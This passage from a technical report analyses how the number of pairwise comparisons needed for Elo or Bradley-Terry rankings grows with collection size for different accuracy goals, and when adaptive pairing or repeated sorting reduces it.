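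*Consensus and fragmentation in academic publication preferences* (2026) deals with the overlap better. About 300 people each compared every pair of the publication venues they had selected. The researchers fitted a ranking to part of each person's answers and tested how well it predicted the rest, which avoids the overlap. They also measured its correlation with the ranking from all the answers, which has the same overlap as the Twitter test. They wanted to compare their own method of choosing pairs with random pairing, so they didn't estimate how the number of comparisons needed grows with the number of venues.

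*Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* reports the test that comes closest to varying N. AI judges compared 2,994 items, and the researchers used the resulting Elo ratings to separate safe items from discriminatory or malicious ones. They measured accuracy against labels that people had checked, so the reference was independent of the comparisons. Accuracy peaked at 91.2% with 58 comparisons per item. Labelling every item safe would have been 80.4% accurate. The researchers' smoothed accuracy curve came within half a percentage point of its maximum at 53 comparisons per item.

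They then repeated the analysis on random subsets of the items. For subsets of 800 or more, the median was still 58 comparisons per item for the peak and 53 for the smoothed threshold. Plain N growth predicts a constant number per item, but this result is weak evidence against the logarithm because the researchers didn't run Elo again for each subset. They took the ratings from the single run on all 2,994 items and changed only which items they used to measure accuracy. An item in a subset of 800 had still faced opponents from the whole collection, so its rating was the same in every analysis.

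A proper test would run Elo separately on 800 items, using only comparisons among them. If 2,994 items need 53 comparisons each, N log N scaling predicts that 800 items would need about 44 each, while linear scaling predicts 53 again. That nine-comparison gap would be hard to detect where the accuracy curve is nearly flat, around its peak. The test should therefore use a lower accuracy target, where the curve is still steep, and a much wider range of collection sizes.

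## How many randomly chosen comparisons does each goal require?

Mathematical theory can distinguish N log N growth from linear growth, which the curves in the previous section could not. With random pairing, some goals need a number of comparisons proportional to N, others need N log N, and an exact ranking of many similar items needs about N³ log N.

Below, n is the number of comparisons, so each of the N items appears in 2n/N of them on average. Many theorems use a slightly different form of random pairing, in which each pair is selected with probability p and judges compare every selected pair L times, making about pLN²/2 comparisons in total.

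### Reaching every item

Judges can't place a comment they never see. If the toxicity team draws its pairs at random, each comparison includes a given comment with probability 2/N, so the chance that all n comparisons miss it is close to e^(−2n/N). The expected number of unseen comments is therefore

N e^(−2n/N)

After 2,000 comparisons of 1,000 comments, the average comment has appeared four times, but about 18 have never appeared. Elo would leave those 18 at 1500 points, where they would look like average comments. The expected number falls to one at

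n = (N/2) ln N

which is 3,454 for 1,000 comments. The logarithm comes from the luck of the draw. Every further 500 comparisons leave 37% of the unseen comments still unseen, and it takes 6.9 such steps to get from 1,000 down to one. Even at 3,454 comparisons, there is a 63% chance that at least one comment is missing. About 5,800 comparisons reduce that chance to 1%.

Random comparisons also connect the whole graph at about this point. Small groups of items could still be linked to each other but cut off from the rest, but this is very rare. At 3,454 comparisons, the expected number of isolated pairs is 0.003. In terms of p, the threshold is ln N/N. Below it, the items may split into two groups with no comparison between them, which makes an overall ranking impossible (*Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates*, 2025). At half the threshold, at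 least √N items, or about 32 of the 1,000 comments, are never compared with anything (Shah and Wainwright, *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, 2015).

Under Ford's condition, a batch fit needs every item to have at least one win and one loss, as well as a connected graph. If all the comments were equally toxic, each would win any given comparison with probability 1/N, so after n comparisons about N e^(−n/N) comments would have no wins and as many would have no losses. After 3,454 comparisons, roughly 62 comments would therefore have no finite best-fitting score. It takes about N ln N comparisons, or 6,908, to leave only one comment without a win and one without a loss, and more if some comments are so toxic that they hardly ever lose.

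These logarithms rarely matter in a study where people judge each item many times. With 20 comparisons per item, the expected number of unseen items stays below one until there are 485 million items. Items with no wins would start to appear at about 22,000 items.

Fang and colleagues warn that the usual random-graph model leaves out the clustering and the uneven numbers of comparisons per item found in real networks. This is a serious limitation for sports results, where league and skill determine who plays whom, but it matters much less for researchers who draw their own pairs at random.

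### A fixed average error in the scores

Suppose the team wants scores with a typical (root-mean-square) error of 50 Elo points. One comparison between two equal items carries 1/4 of a unit of information about each score, in natural units, and an item's squared error is about one divided by its total information. With 2n/N comparisons per item, the average squared error is therefore about

2N/n

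Fifty points is 0.288 natural units, so the team needs about 24,000 comparisons for 1,000 comments and about 240,000 for 10,000 comments, or 48 per comment in both cases.

The theorem described earlier, which compared ratings with comparisons, implies the same linear growth. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) also covers other ways of choosing the pairs. If the comparisons are well spread, a batch fit that keeps the scores within a known range has an average squared error of at most a constant times N/n. The minimax error, the smallest error that any method can guarantee, scales the same way, so no other method of calculating the scores could make the required number of comparisons grow more slowly than N.

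Without a known range for the scores, the minimax error is infinite, because an item that wins every comparison might be slightly or vastly better than its opponents.

Shah and colleagues ran a simulation whose results contrast with the collapse onto N log N in the previous section. They drew pairs at random, simulated judgements under Thurstone's model with scores between −1 and 1, and fitted all the judgements at once. When they divided the total squared error by N², the curves for different numbers of items converged to a single curve. Total error is N times the average error, so this is the pattern we would expect if the number of comparisons needed for a given average error grows linearly with N. However, the simulation measured the error of a batch fit, not the F1 score of Elo labels.

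The choice of pairs affects the result through the spectral gap of the comparison graph. Suppose the errors in the estimated scores add up to zero and their squares add up to one. For each judgement, take the difference between the two items' errors and square it, then average over all the judgements. If this average is small, the errors are hard to detect, because the wrong scores predict nearly the same results as the right ones. The spectral gap is the smallest average that any such set of errors can have.

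When pairs are drawn at random from all the items, the average is about 2/N for every pattern, so the spectral gap is also about 2/N, the largest any graph can have. The average squared error is at most a constant divided by the product of the gap and n, so a gap of 2/N gives the N/n rate.

Poorly connected graphs need many more comparisons. Suppose judges compare all pairs within 500 English comments and all pairs within 500 Finnish comments, but only one English comment with one Finnish comment. If the team spreads its judgements evenly over these 249,501 pairs, it needs about 250,000 judgements to get one across the two languages. Almost no judgement can then reveal an error that adds 100 points to every Finnish score. Graph theorists call this shape a barbell, and the number of comparisons it needs for a fixed average error grows at least as fast as N². A chain of items, each compared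 only with its neighbours, has the same problem.

Shah and colleagues show that the total squared error grows at the same rate on an expander as when all pairs are compared, even if each item has only a fixed number of opponents. An expander is a sparse graph in which every group of items has many links to the rest. In their simulations of several graph shapes, the error for graphs with this growth rate was at most about nine times N²/n, a far smaller constant than the proofs guarantee.

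### The same target with Elo

The batch-fit theorem doesn't cover Elo, but the guarantee that Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti proved for time-averaged ratings does. With high probability, the average squared error of ratings averaged over n comparisons is at most

C e^(4M)/(λN) × (η + (log N)²/(λn))

Here C is a constant, M is the largest absolute score in natural units, η is the step size and λ is the spectral gap. For random pairing, λ is about 2/N, so the expression becomes

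(C/2) e^(4M) × (η + N(log N)²/(2n))

To reach a fixed error, the team first chooses a step size small enough to keep the η term within that error. The other term then stays fixed if n grows as N(log N)². Going from 1,000 to 10,000 items therefore increases n 18-fold, compared with 13-fold if it grew as N log N. The initial period, which the average leaves out, needs only about N log N comparisons.

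The guarantee also requires a cap that keeps every rating between −M and M. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti found in experiments that ratings stayed bounded without the cap if η was small enough.

The factor e^(4M) makes the guarantee very sensitive to the spread of the scores. Raising M from 1 to 2, so that items may lie up to 347 Elo points from the mean instead of 174, multiplies the limit by about 55. Some of this increase is real, because lopsided comparisons carry little information, but much of it probably comes from the method of proof.

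The theorem gives an upper limit and doesn't show that Elo needs N(log N)² comparisons. Two other results in the same paper imply that the number of comparisons needed to reach a given expected average error grows linearly with N. The first considers two Elo runs that process the same judgements from different starting ratings. The expected squared distance between them shrinks by at least a fraction e^(−2M)η/(4N) per comparison, so the effect of the starting ratings fades after a number of comparisons proportional to N. The second is the pair of limits on bias and variance given earlier in the report, which don't depend on N when pairing is random. Together, these results mean that with a small enough fixed step, the expected average squared error falls below any chosen target after a number of comparisons proportional to N. The main theorem has extra logarithms because it guarantees something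 stronger, that the chance of missing the target becomes tiny as N grows.

The starting ratings can still affect later ratings for a long time. With M = 1 and K = 32, the proven rate is about 30 times slower than the rate from the rough calculation behind the earlier table of K values. Real competitions can fall short even of the faster rate. *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians* (Szczecinski, 2026) analysed six years of FIFA's rankings of men's national football teams, which use Elo, and found that the vast majority of teams' ratings had not converged.

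### Every score accurate at once

An average can hide a few bad scores. If the team wants every one of its 1,000 scores to be accurate, it has to worry about the unluckiest comment. The largest of N independent errors that follow a normal curve is about √(2 ln N) times the typical error, or 3.7 times for 1,000 items. Keeping it fixed therefore takes 2 ln N times as many comparisons as keeping the average fixed:

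n ≈ 4N ln N / (largest acceptable error)²

Keeping the error to at most 50 points on every comment requires about 330,000 comparisons for 1,000 comments, roughly 14 times the 24,000 needed for a typical error of 50 points. For 10,000 comments, it requires about 4.4 million, since the number of comparisons grows as N log N, where N is the number of comments.

Chen, Gao and Zhang (2021), in *Partial Recovery for Top-k Ranking*, proved both growth rates for the ordinary batch fit. If the range of scores is bounded and p is at least a large enough multiple of log N/N, the average squared error is at most a constant times N/n and the largest is at most a constant times N log N/n, which are the best possible rates.

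Their proof assumes that every pair is equally likely. But if few judges read both languages, the team draws English–Finnish pairs less often than pairs in one language. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) allows the probabilities to differ in any way and bases its guarantee on the least likely pair. The largest error goes to zero if N times that pair's probability grows faster than (log N)². With equal probabilities, this means slightly more than N(log N)² comparisons, one logarithm more than in the uniform theorem.

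Han and colleagues' error limit for a particular pair treats each comparison as a one-ohm resistor. The effective resistance between two items is the resistance of the whole network measured from one to the other, and it is low when many short routes connect them. If two comments have 20 well-spread comparisons each, the effective resistance between them is about 0.1 ohm, and the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 110 Elo points if the opponents are evenly matched. If a chain of ten single comparisons were the only connection, the resistance would be 10 ohms and the variance of the difference would be 100 times as large. The limit also includes a second term, which depends on how well the whole graph is connected.

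Yang and Ma (2026), in *Graph-monotone entrywise guarantees for MLE and Rank Centrality on general comparison graphs*, bound the largest error for any fixed comparison graph, random or not. Their bound depends on a spectral gap computed from the number of times judges compared each pair. Adding comparisons never lowers this gap, so it never weakens the guarantee. Under uniform random pairing, the number of comparisons this guarantee needs grows as N(log N)³. The true requirement is still N log N, since the extra logarithms come from the broader proof.

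None of these results is about Elo. The theorem by Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti limits only the average error, so a few ratings can be far off.

### An exact top ten

Suppose the team wants to send the ten most toxic comments to a moderator, with no mistakes. The difficulty depends on the gap Δ between the scores of the tenth and eleventh comments, because the smaller the gap, the smaller the error that can swap them.

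The required number follows from the largest errors on each side of the boundary. Let e be the typical error. The most underrated of the top k items is too low by up to about e√(2 ln k), and the most overrated of the other N−k items is too high by up to about e√(2 ln(N−k)). The top k is safe if these two errors together are smaller than Δ. Substituting e² = VN/(2n) gives

n > (VN/Δ²) × (√ln k + √ln(N−k))²

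V is 4 when all the items have nearly equal scores, and it rises as the scores spread out because more comparisons become lopsided. For a fixed k or a fixed share of the items, the right-hand side grows as N log N/Δ².

Chen and colleagues proved that this is the exact boundary in large collections. A batch fit recovers the top k if n exceeds the boundary by any fixed percentage. If n is below it, every method fails at least 95% of the time for some arrangement of the scores. The proof of this second result assumes many repeated judgements of each selected pair.

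For the top 10 of 1,000 comments, with a 100-point gap at the boundary and 347 points between the best and worst, the worst-case value of V is about 9.4. The formula gives about 490,000 comparisons, nearly as many as there are pairs of comments. Halving the gap to 50 points raises this to almost two million.

The N log N growth assumes that the gap stays the same as the collection grows. If the scores fill a fixed range, the gap can't stay the same at every boundary, because more items have to fit into that range. On a normal curve, items are sparser toward the top, so the gaps there shrink slowly. Gaps near the middle shrink in proportion to 1/N.

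The rule holds for any pattern of win probabilities, not just those that fit the Bradley–Terry model. Shah and Wainwright showed that counting each item's wins recovers the top k with about 32N ln N/gap² comparisons. Here the gap is the difference between the kth and (k+1)th items' chances of beating a randomly chosen item. They also proved that no method can reliably succeed in every case with only about N ln N/(98 × gap²) comparisons. The two bounds grow at the same rate, but their constants differ by a factor of more than 3,000.

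In simulations with 500 items, counting found the top 125 without error under five kinds of win probabilities that met the gap condition. These included a mixture of two groups of judges with opposite preferences. A more complex method designed for the Bradley–Terry model often failed when the data didn't follow that model.

Allowing a few mistakes greatly reduces the number of comparisons needed. If the team accepts up to h wrong items in its top k, that number depends on the score gap between the items ranked k − h and k + h + 1. For evenly spaced scores and h = 50, this gap is 101 times as wide as the gap between neighbours, so the required number of comparisons falls by a factor of about 10,000.

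### An exact order

A complete ranking without mistakes has to get every neighbouring pair right. The chance that random errors reverse two neighbours with gap Δ is roughly exp(−nΔ²/(2VN)). There are N−1 neighbouring pairs, so the expected number of reversals falls below one when

n > 2VN ln N/Δ²

If 1,000 comments are evenly spaced over 347 points, neighbours are about a third of a point apart, and the more toxic of two neighbours would win 50.05% of their comparisons. The formula gives about 16 billion comparisons, or more than 30,000 for every pair.

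If the ratings stay within a fixed range, Δ shrinks as 1/N and 1/Δ² grows as N², so the total number of comparisons grows as N³ log N. Judging every pair once provides about N²/2 comparisons, so an exact order requires about N log N repeats of each pair. Repeats help only if they are independent, which usually means asking new judges.

The general result comes from Chen, Gao and Zhang (2021), in *Optimal Full Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*. Write β for the smallest gap between neighbours. When β is larger than about 1/N, the average number of misplaced neighbours per item falls as exp(−c × Lpβ), where c stands for a factor that stays between fixed limits. To make even one mistake unlikely, Lpβ has to grow as log N. The total, LpN²/2, then grows as

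N² log N/β

If β is close to 1/N, the total is N³ log N, the same as for a fixed range of scores. If the range grows almost as fast as N, so that β shrinks very slowly, the total is roughly N², ignoring logarithmic factors.

Spreading the items out helps less than expected because it makes the results of most random pairs predictable. Suppose neighbours are 17 points apart, which puts the best and worst of 1,000 comments almost 17,000 points apart. Only about 6% of random pairs are then close enough for the weaker item to have at least a 5% chance of winning. The other 94% give the team almost no information about neighbouring comments. A wider gap makes each neighbouring pair easier to separate but leaves each item with fewer useful opponents.

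The theorem requires the items to be roughly evenly spaced, meaning that the gap between any two is within a constant factor of β times the number of places between them. The pairing probability p must also be much larger than both log N/N and β log N, so that the comparisons among close opponents form a connected graph of their own. Since p can't exceed 1, β must shrink faster than 1/log N, so the theorem narrowly excludes a fixed gap between neighbours. The method that achieves the rate also needs L to be much larger than log N. It uses some judgements to divide the items into leagues and then fits the scores within neighbouring leagues.

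Elo with a fixed K can't reach an exact order however many comparisons it uses, because its ratings keep fluctuating by much more than the gaps between neighbouring items. With a batch fit, or Elo with a shrinking K, further comparisons could at least improve the order.

### An order that is roughly right

Few users need to know whether a comment is 412th or 413th. If a study accepts an average error in rank equal to a fixed percentage of N, the number of comparisons it needs again grows linearly with N.

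If comments are spread evenly over 347 points, an average error of 35 points is a tenth of the range. It moves a comment by about 100 places among 1,000, or 1,000 places among 10,000. The error depends only on the number of comparisons per item, so to reach it the team needs about 35,000 comparisons for the smaller collection and 350,000 for the larger one.

The full-ranking theorem gives the same result when judgements are too few to separate neighbours. For a fixed range of scores, Chen and colleagues found that the average displacement is proportional to N√(N/n), so keeping it at a fixed share of N requires n to grow in proportion to N. Strictly, the theorem establishes this linear growth only when p is much larger than log N/N, which is roughly the level needed to connect the graph.

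Mao, Weed and Rigollet (2017), in *Minimax Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Noisy Sorting*, remove that requirement under a different model of judging. They assume that the better item wins every comparison with probability at least ½ + λ, where λ here is a fixed advantage and has nothing to do with the spectral gap. With n random comparisons, the best possible method leaves a number of misordered pairs proportional to

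N³/(nλ²)

as long as this is smaller than the total number of pairs. There are about N²/2 pairs, so the misordered share is proportional to N/(nλ²). To keep the share at, say, 5%, the number of comparisons has to grow only in proportion to N, with no logarithm. Items that nobody has seen don't spoil the result, because they are a small share of the collection and the goal allows some mistakes.

The optimal method in that proof takes too long to compute for large collections. Mao and colleagues also give a fast method that comes within a power of log N of the same accuracy. Their model understates the difficulty of ordering close items, because it assumes that even immediate neighbours differ by a fixed advantage. Doubling the comparisons halves the number of misordered pairs in their model, whereas halving that number in a Bradley–Terry model with a fixed range takes four times as many comparisons.

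### The goals side by side

| Goal | Growth with random pairing | Main condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every item seen, graph connected | (N/2) ln N | Pairs equally likely | Shah and Wainwright |
| Fixed average error, batch fit | N | Bounded scores | Shah and colleagues |
| Fixed average error, Elo | At most N(log N)², with high probability | Capped, time-averaged ratings | Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti |
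| Most items on the correct side of a middle cut | N | Clear gap at the cut | Chen and colleagues, on top k |
| Order correct to within a fixed share of pairs | N | Better item has a fixed advantage | Mao and colleagues |
| Every score within a fixed error | N log N | Bounded scores | Chen and colleagues, on top k |
| Exact top k | N log N/Δ² | Gap Δ at the boundary | Chen and colleagues, on top k |
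| Exact order, range growing almost as fast as N | About N², times logarithms | Nearly even spacing | Chen and colleagues, on full ranking |
| Exact order, fixed range | N³ log N | Nearly even spacing, repeated pairs | Chen and colleagues, on full ranking |

The yes/no split that Narimanzadeh and colleagues tested needs a number of comparisons that grows linearly with the number of items. Chen and colleagues showed that when a split puts a fixed share of the items on each side, the share of misplaced items falls exponentially with nΔ²/(VN). With a fixed gap and a fixed range of scores, this share depends only on the number of comparisons per item. Finding the top five is harder, even if some mistakes are allowed, because there are only five places and a few of the hundreds of other items will be overrated by luck. Getting even most of the five right takes N log N comparisons.

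Real scores seldom have a clear gap in the middle, but linear growth doesn't depend on one. If the true scores and the errors both follow normal curves, with standard deviations s and e, the share of items on the wrong side of the middle is

(1/π) × arctan(e/s)

With half the items on each side, F1 is one minus this share. An F1 of 0.9 therefore corresponds to errors about a third as large as the spread of the scores, whether there are 40 items or 32,768. A fixed number of comparisons per item achieves that, as long as the spread and the judges' noise stay the same. An F1 of exactly 1 also requires the two middle items to be in the right order. If the scores follow a normal curve, the gap between those items shrinks as 1/N, so the total number of comparisons needed grows as about N³.

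## Can choosing the pairs reduce the number of comparisons?

Adaptive pairing uses the results so far to choose the next pair. If judges never made mistakes, the toxicity team could use it to put 1,000 comments in exact order with about 9,000 comparisons, while random pairing would need almost all of the 499,500 pairs. With real judgements, the reduction is usually much smaller. It is largest when the items are widely spread or the study needs an exact cut-off. Adaptive pairing can also make the scores look more reliable than they are.

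### Sorting when every answer is right

A thousand comments have 1,000! possible orders (1 × 2 × 3 and so on up to 1,000). A yes/no answer can at best halve the number of orders that remain possible, so finding the right one takes at least

log₂(1000!) ≈ 8,530 answers

For N items, log₂(N!) is roughly N log₂ N − 1.44N, so the minimum grows as N log N.

A simple method called binary insertion comes close to this limit. It adds the comments to an ordered list one at a time. A judge compares each new comment with the one in the middle of the list, then with the one in the middle of the half where it belongs, and repeats this until its place is found. The last comment needs at most 10 comparisons, and ordering all 1,000 takes at most 8,977.

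The method skips comparisons whose results follow from earlier ones. If C belongs above B, and B above A, nobody has to compare C with A. Random pairing benefits much less from such inference, because two neighbours in the order have identical results against every other comment, so only a direct comparison can separate them. Random pairing has to cover nearly every pair before it includes all 999 pairs of neighbours.

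This is the best-known source of N log N growth, but it depends on correct answers and carefully chosen pairs, so it gives no reason to expect the same growth from noisy judgements of random pairs.

### Mistakes at a fixed rate

Suppose instead that each answer is wrong with probability p, whichever two comments the judge sees, and that the team can ask about the same pair again and get a fresh answer. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, found exactly how many comparisons an almost certainly correct order then takes, apart from terms that grow more slowly than N log N:

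[1/I(p) + 1/((1 − 2p) log₂((1 − p)/p))] × N log₂ N

where I(p) = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the information in one answer, in bits.

The first fraction accounts for the comparisons needed to find roughly where each item belongs. At p = 0.2, an answer carries 0.278 bits, so the team needs 3.6 answers to learn as much as it would from one error-free answer.

The second fraction comes from checking neighbours. Suppose the team keeps asking about two neighbouring comments until one is five votes ahead. With 20% errors, each vote multiplies the odds by four, so a five-vote lead means odds of 1,024 to one. Reaching that lead takes 8.3 votes on average. Over all 999 neighbouring pairs, this adds about 0.83 × N log₂ N comparisons.

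The two fractions add up to 4.43, which gives about 44,000 comparisons for 1,000 comments, or 9% of the number of pairs.

| Wrong answers | Multiple of N log₂ N | Comparisons for 1,000 items |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 1.00 | 9,970 |
| 10% | 2.28 | 22,700 |
| 20% | 4.43 | 44,100 |
| 30% | 10.5 | 104,000 |
| 40% | 43.0 | 428,000 |
| 45% | 173 | 1,720,000 |

These figures are approximate for a collection this small; the first row, for example, should be 8,530. When judges make errors, the missing terms can also make the true number higher. A five-vote lead still leaves about one wrong pair among the 999 on average, and the team would need a six-vote lead to reduce that to a quarter of a pair.

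To rank 1,000 comments, Gu and Xu's method would first put about 100 randomly chosen comments in order. It would then use noisy binary search to place each remaining comment between two of these, with about 10% landing in the wrong place at this stage. Finally, it would carefully sort each small group and move the misplaced comments.

With random pairing, the same model would require more than ten million comparisons. Two neighbouring comments in the ranking still have the same chance of winning against any other comment, so only direct comparisons can show which ranks higher. Each neighbouring pair needs a few dozen of these, and a random draw picks a given pair only once in 499,500 tries on average.

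### When asking again doesn't help

A judge who sees the same two comments twice will probably give the same answer, right or wrong. Braverman and Mossel (2018) studied this case in *Noisy sorting without resampling*. In their model, each pair has one fixed answer, which is correct with probability at least ½ + γ, and errors on different pairs are independent.

The team then can't recover the exact order. With 20% errors, about 200 of the 999 neighbouring pairs have the wrong answer, and asking again won't correct them. The team can still look for the order that contradicts the fewest answers. Braverman and Mossel proved that the average item in this order is misplaced by a number of places that doesn't grow with the collection, and the worst-placed item by a number proportional to log N. They also showed that a method that chooses its pairs needs only about N log N answers to reach this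 accuracy.

The proof compares the number of wrong orders with the chance that each one matches the answers as well as the true order does. A wrong order can do so only if at least half the answers on the pairs it reverses are wrong. If it reverses d pairs, the chance of that is at most exp(−2dγ²). There are many badly wrong orders, but each reverses many pairs. Once the average displacement passes a certain constant, the chance that a given order matches this well falls faster than the number of such orders rises.

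The sorting procedure in the proof is far too slow to use. Its running time is N raised to a power that grows as 1/γ⁴, and 1/γ⁴ is 123 when judges are wrong 20% of the time. Gu and Xu cite a fast method with the same kind of accuracy, but its guarantee holds only when judges are wrong less than 6.25% of the time.

### Real errors are concentrated on close pairs

Both of these models, like the fixed-advantage model in the previous section, understate how hard it is to judge close pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the error rate for such pairs approaches 50%, and sorting requires many decisions about them.

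In the earlier example of 1,000 comments evenly spaced over 347 Elo points, judges choose correctly between neighbours 50.05% of the time. At that rate, waiting for a decisive lead in votes would take about 3.5 million judgements per neighbouring pair, or 3.5 billion in total. The total grows as N³ log N, as it does with random pairing. Choosing the pairs therefore can't make it practical to find the exact order of many similar items.

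Adaptive pairing can do much more for a top ten. Heckel, Shah and colleagues (2016), in *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help*, showed that the number of comparisons needed to find the top k is, up to logarithmic factors, proportional to

Σ 1/gap²

The sum has one term for each item. An item's gap is the difference between its chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent and that of the nearest item on the other side of the cut-off. Random pairing instead gives every item as many comparisons as the hardest item needs, so the total number of comparisons is proportional to N divided by the square of the smallest gap.

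If the comments' scores are evenly spaced, a comment two places from the cut-off needs a quarter as many comparisons as one right next to it, a comment three places away needs a ninth, and so on. To find the top 10 of 1,000 comments, adaptive pairing then needs 3.2 times as many comparisons in total as the hardest comment needs alone. Random pairing needs 1,000 times as many as the hardest comment, so adaptive pairing reduces the total about 300-fold, ignoring logarithms and constant factors. When the gaps between scores are about 1/N, Heckel and colleagues give the growth in comparisons as N² for adaptive pairing and N³ for random pairing, again ignoring logarithms.

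The saving disappears if the top ten comments share one score and the other 990 share another. Every comment is then equally hard to classify, so the team has no easy ones to drop.

The method chooses which comments to keep judging, but it picks their opponents at random rather than looking for close ones. Each undecided comment is compared with one opponent per round. Once its share of wins is clearly on one side of the cut-off, it gets no further comparisons of its own. The stopping rule is very cautious. With 1,000 comments and a 10% allowed chance of failure, a comment would still need a lead of about 16 percentage points after 10,000 rounds. A real study would have to use a looser rule and accept a weaker guarantee.

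Heckel and colleagues also proved that assuming the Bradley–Terry model reduces the number of comparisons needed by at most a logarithmic factor when no item is almost certain to beat another. When some items almost always beat others, the assumption can reduce the number much more, and the choice of opponent becomes important.

### Why close opponents are more informative

On the logistic curve, the chance of winning, p, rises with the score gap at the rate p(1 − p), so it changes fastest when two items are equal. The variance of a single result is also p(1 − p). The information that one comparison gives about the gap is the square of the slope divided by the variance:

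[p(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p)] = p(1 − p)

This is largest at p = ½, where it equals ¼.

| Gap in Elo points | Favourite's chance of winning | Information, as a share of the maximum |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 120 | 67% | 89% |
| 200 | 76% | 73% |
| 400 | 91% | 33% |
| 800 | 99% | 4% |

There is little reason to insist on nearly equal opponents, since a comparison with a two-to-one favourite still gives 89% of the maximum information. But at a gap of 800 points, the team would need about 25 comparisons to learn as much about the gap as it would from one comparison of equals.

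How many comparisons a team could save by matching therefore depends on how widely its items' scores are spread. If comments are spread evenly over 347 points, a random pair provides on average 87% of the information that a perfectly matched pair would, so perfect matching could reduce the comparisons needed for a given average error by only about 13%. If the scores follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 347 points, a random pair provides 48% on average, and perfect matching could save about half the comparisons.

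Even these savings are optimistic, because comparing only close neighbours produces something like the poorly connected chains described earlier. A good adaptive method also needs some comparisons between distant items.

### Sorting over and over

Quicksort, a standard sorting method, provides such a mixture. It picks one comment at random as a pivot and has judges compare every other comment with it, which splits the collection into a more toxic and a less toxic group. It then repeats this within each group until every group has at most one comment. The first pivots are compared with comments from the whole range, while later comparisons are between comments that seem similarly toxic.

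A single run of Quicksort never compares the same pair twice. If judges make no errors, it takes about 2N ln N comparisons, or 13,800 for 1,000 comments. *Just Sort It!* (Maystre and Grossglauser, 2017) showed that when judges do make mistakes, the number still grows no faster than N log N, with high probability.

Ailon proved that, under the Bradley–Terry model, Quicksort puts any two items in the right order with the same probability as one direct comparison, even if no judge compared them. One run on 1,000 items therefore orders all 499,500 pairs, each as reliably as a single judgement.

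From this and a second argument, Maystre and Grossglauser derived limits on the errors in the final order. If the average gap between neighbours stays fixed as N grows, the total displacement grows at most in proportion to N, and the largest displacement at most in proportion to log N. Braverman and Mossel found the same growth rates for a fixed error rate.

However, a fixed gap between neighbours means the range of scores grows with the number of items. In one of Maystre and Grossglauser's simulations, 200 items covered about 7,000 Elo points. For the comments that cover only 347 points, Ailon's theorem implies that one run of Quicksort would put just 65% of pairs in the right order. By the rough error formulas in the previous section, a batch fit of 12,000 random comparisons would get nearly 80% right. Quicksort's order is less accurate because one early wrong answer can permanently put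 a comment in the wrong half.

Maystre and Grossglauser's practical strategy avoids this waste by sorting the items repeatedly until the budget runs out, discarding the resulting orders, and fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all the comparisons. They tested it on two real collections, using both Quicksort and Mergesort, which builds an ordered list by merging shorter ones.

The first test used 5,000 people's rankings of sushi, which covered 100 types and yielded 225,000 pairwise choices. Whenever a method selected a pair, the researchers drew one of the recorded choices for that pair at random. Sorting gave noticeably better rankings than random pairing. After one complete sort, which took just under 1,000 comparisons, it did as well as much more complex methods that calculate which pair should be most informative.

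The second test used 6,120 animated images that website visitors had compared for how well they expressed happiness. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the visitors' choices and used it to simulate new ones. After a million comparisons, the total displacement with random pairing was 14% larger than with Quicksort and 23% larger than with Mergesort. Mergesort reached any given accuracy with about half as many comparisons as random pairing. Because the simulated choices followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, this test doesn't show how well sorting works when judges' choices don't follow the model.

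In the same experiment, when the researchers compared each image only with the two closest to it in the current ranking, the displacement after a million comparisons was more than five times as large as with random pairing. In the sushi test, always choosing the most uncertain pair also gave steadily worse results as comparisons accumulated, because the method kept returning to a few pairs that were hard to separate.

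Sorting is also fast to run. For 1,000 items, it took less than a hundred-thousandth of a second to choose a pair, while the two most complex methods took 40 and 71 seconds, which is too long to keep a judge waiting.

A program described in *Resorting Media Ratings* helps people re-rank films or books by asking them to compare neighbours in the current order, with a preference for items whose scores are uncertain. It picks some starting items at random, because it got stuck when it always took the most uncertain one. By default it asks N ln N + 1 questions, on the grounds that noisy sorting takes O(N log N) comparisons, but the growth rate alone doesn't justify that number. For 1,000 items, it would ask 6,909 questions, or about 14 comparisons per item. Even if every pair were perfectly matched, the typical error would be about 93 Elo points.

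### Matching by rating and ranking short lists

In the simulations of 1,000 texts described earlier, Haak and Schaer found that pairing texts with similar Elo ratings consistently beat random pairing.

Their texts' scores were widely spread compared with the judge's errors, which favours matching. In the evenly spread collection, 83% of random pairs are more than 90 points apart. At that distance, the simulated judge is right at least 80% of the time unless it misreads a text. A collection of more similar texts would probably gain less from matching.

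Haak and Schaer also tried dropping texts from both ends of the ranking, 20% at a time, after eight rounds. This cut the number of comparisons from 12,000 to 4,759 and lowered the correlation with the true ranking from 0.92 to 0.89.

Ranking short lists saved more. A judge who puts ten texts in order settles 45 pairs at once. In the best design, every text appeared in three lists of ten, which makes 300 lists and 13,500 implied comparisons. Haak and Schaer counted each list as five separate comparisons, for a total of 1,500. The resulting scores had a correlation of 0.93 with the true ranking, compared with 0.92 for 12,000 separate comparisons.

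Counting each list as five units accounts for the effort of reading, since five pairs also contain ten texts, but not for the effort of deciding. Putting ten texts in order takes at least 22 yes/no decisions, so 300 lists require at least 6,600. Measured by decisions, the lists take a little over half as much effort as the separate comparisons, rather than an eighth.

The implied comparisons are also less informative than separate ones. In the simulations, lists gave worse scores than the same number of separate comparisons. If a judge misreads one text, up to nine of the implied comparisons can be wrong together. Treating all 45 as independent in a batch fit will therefore give standard errors that are too small.

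The judges in the real-data tests described earlier were language models, and their ranked lists were almost as accurate as separate comparisons. This work did not test whether people can rank ten texts as carefully as they compare two. The toxicity team could run a small pilot to find out for short comments, but ten essays would be a lot to keep in mind.

### When adaptive pairing inflates reliability

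Adaptive pairing has caused a long dispute in education, where examiners use it to score students' work. Studies there usually report a statistic called scale separation reliability:

reliability = (SD² − MSE) / SD²

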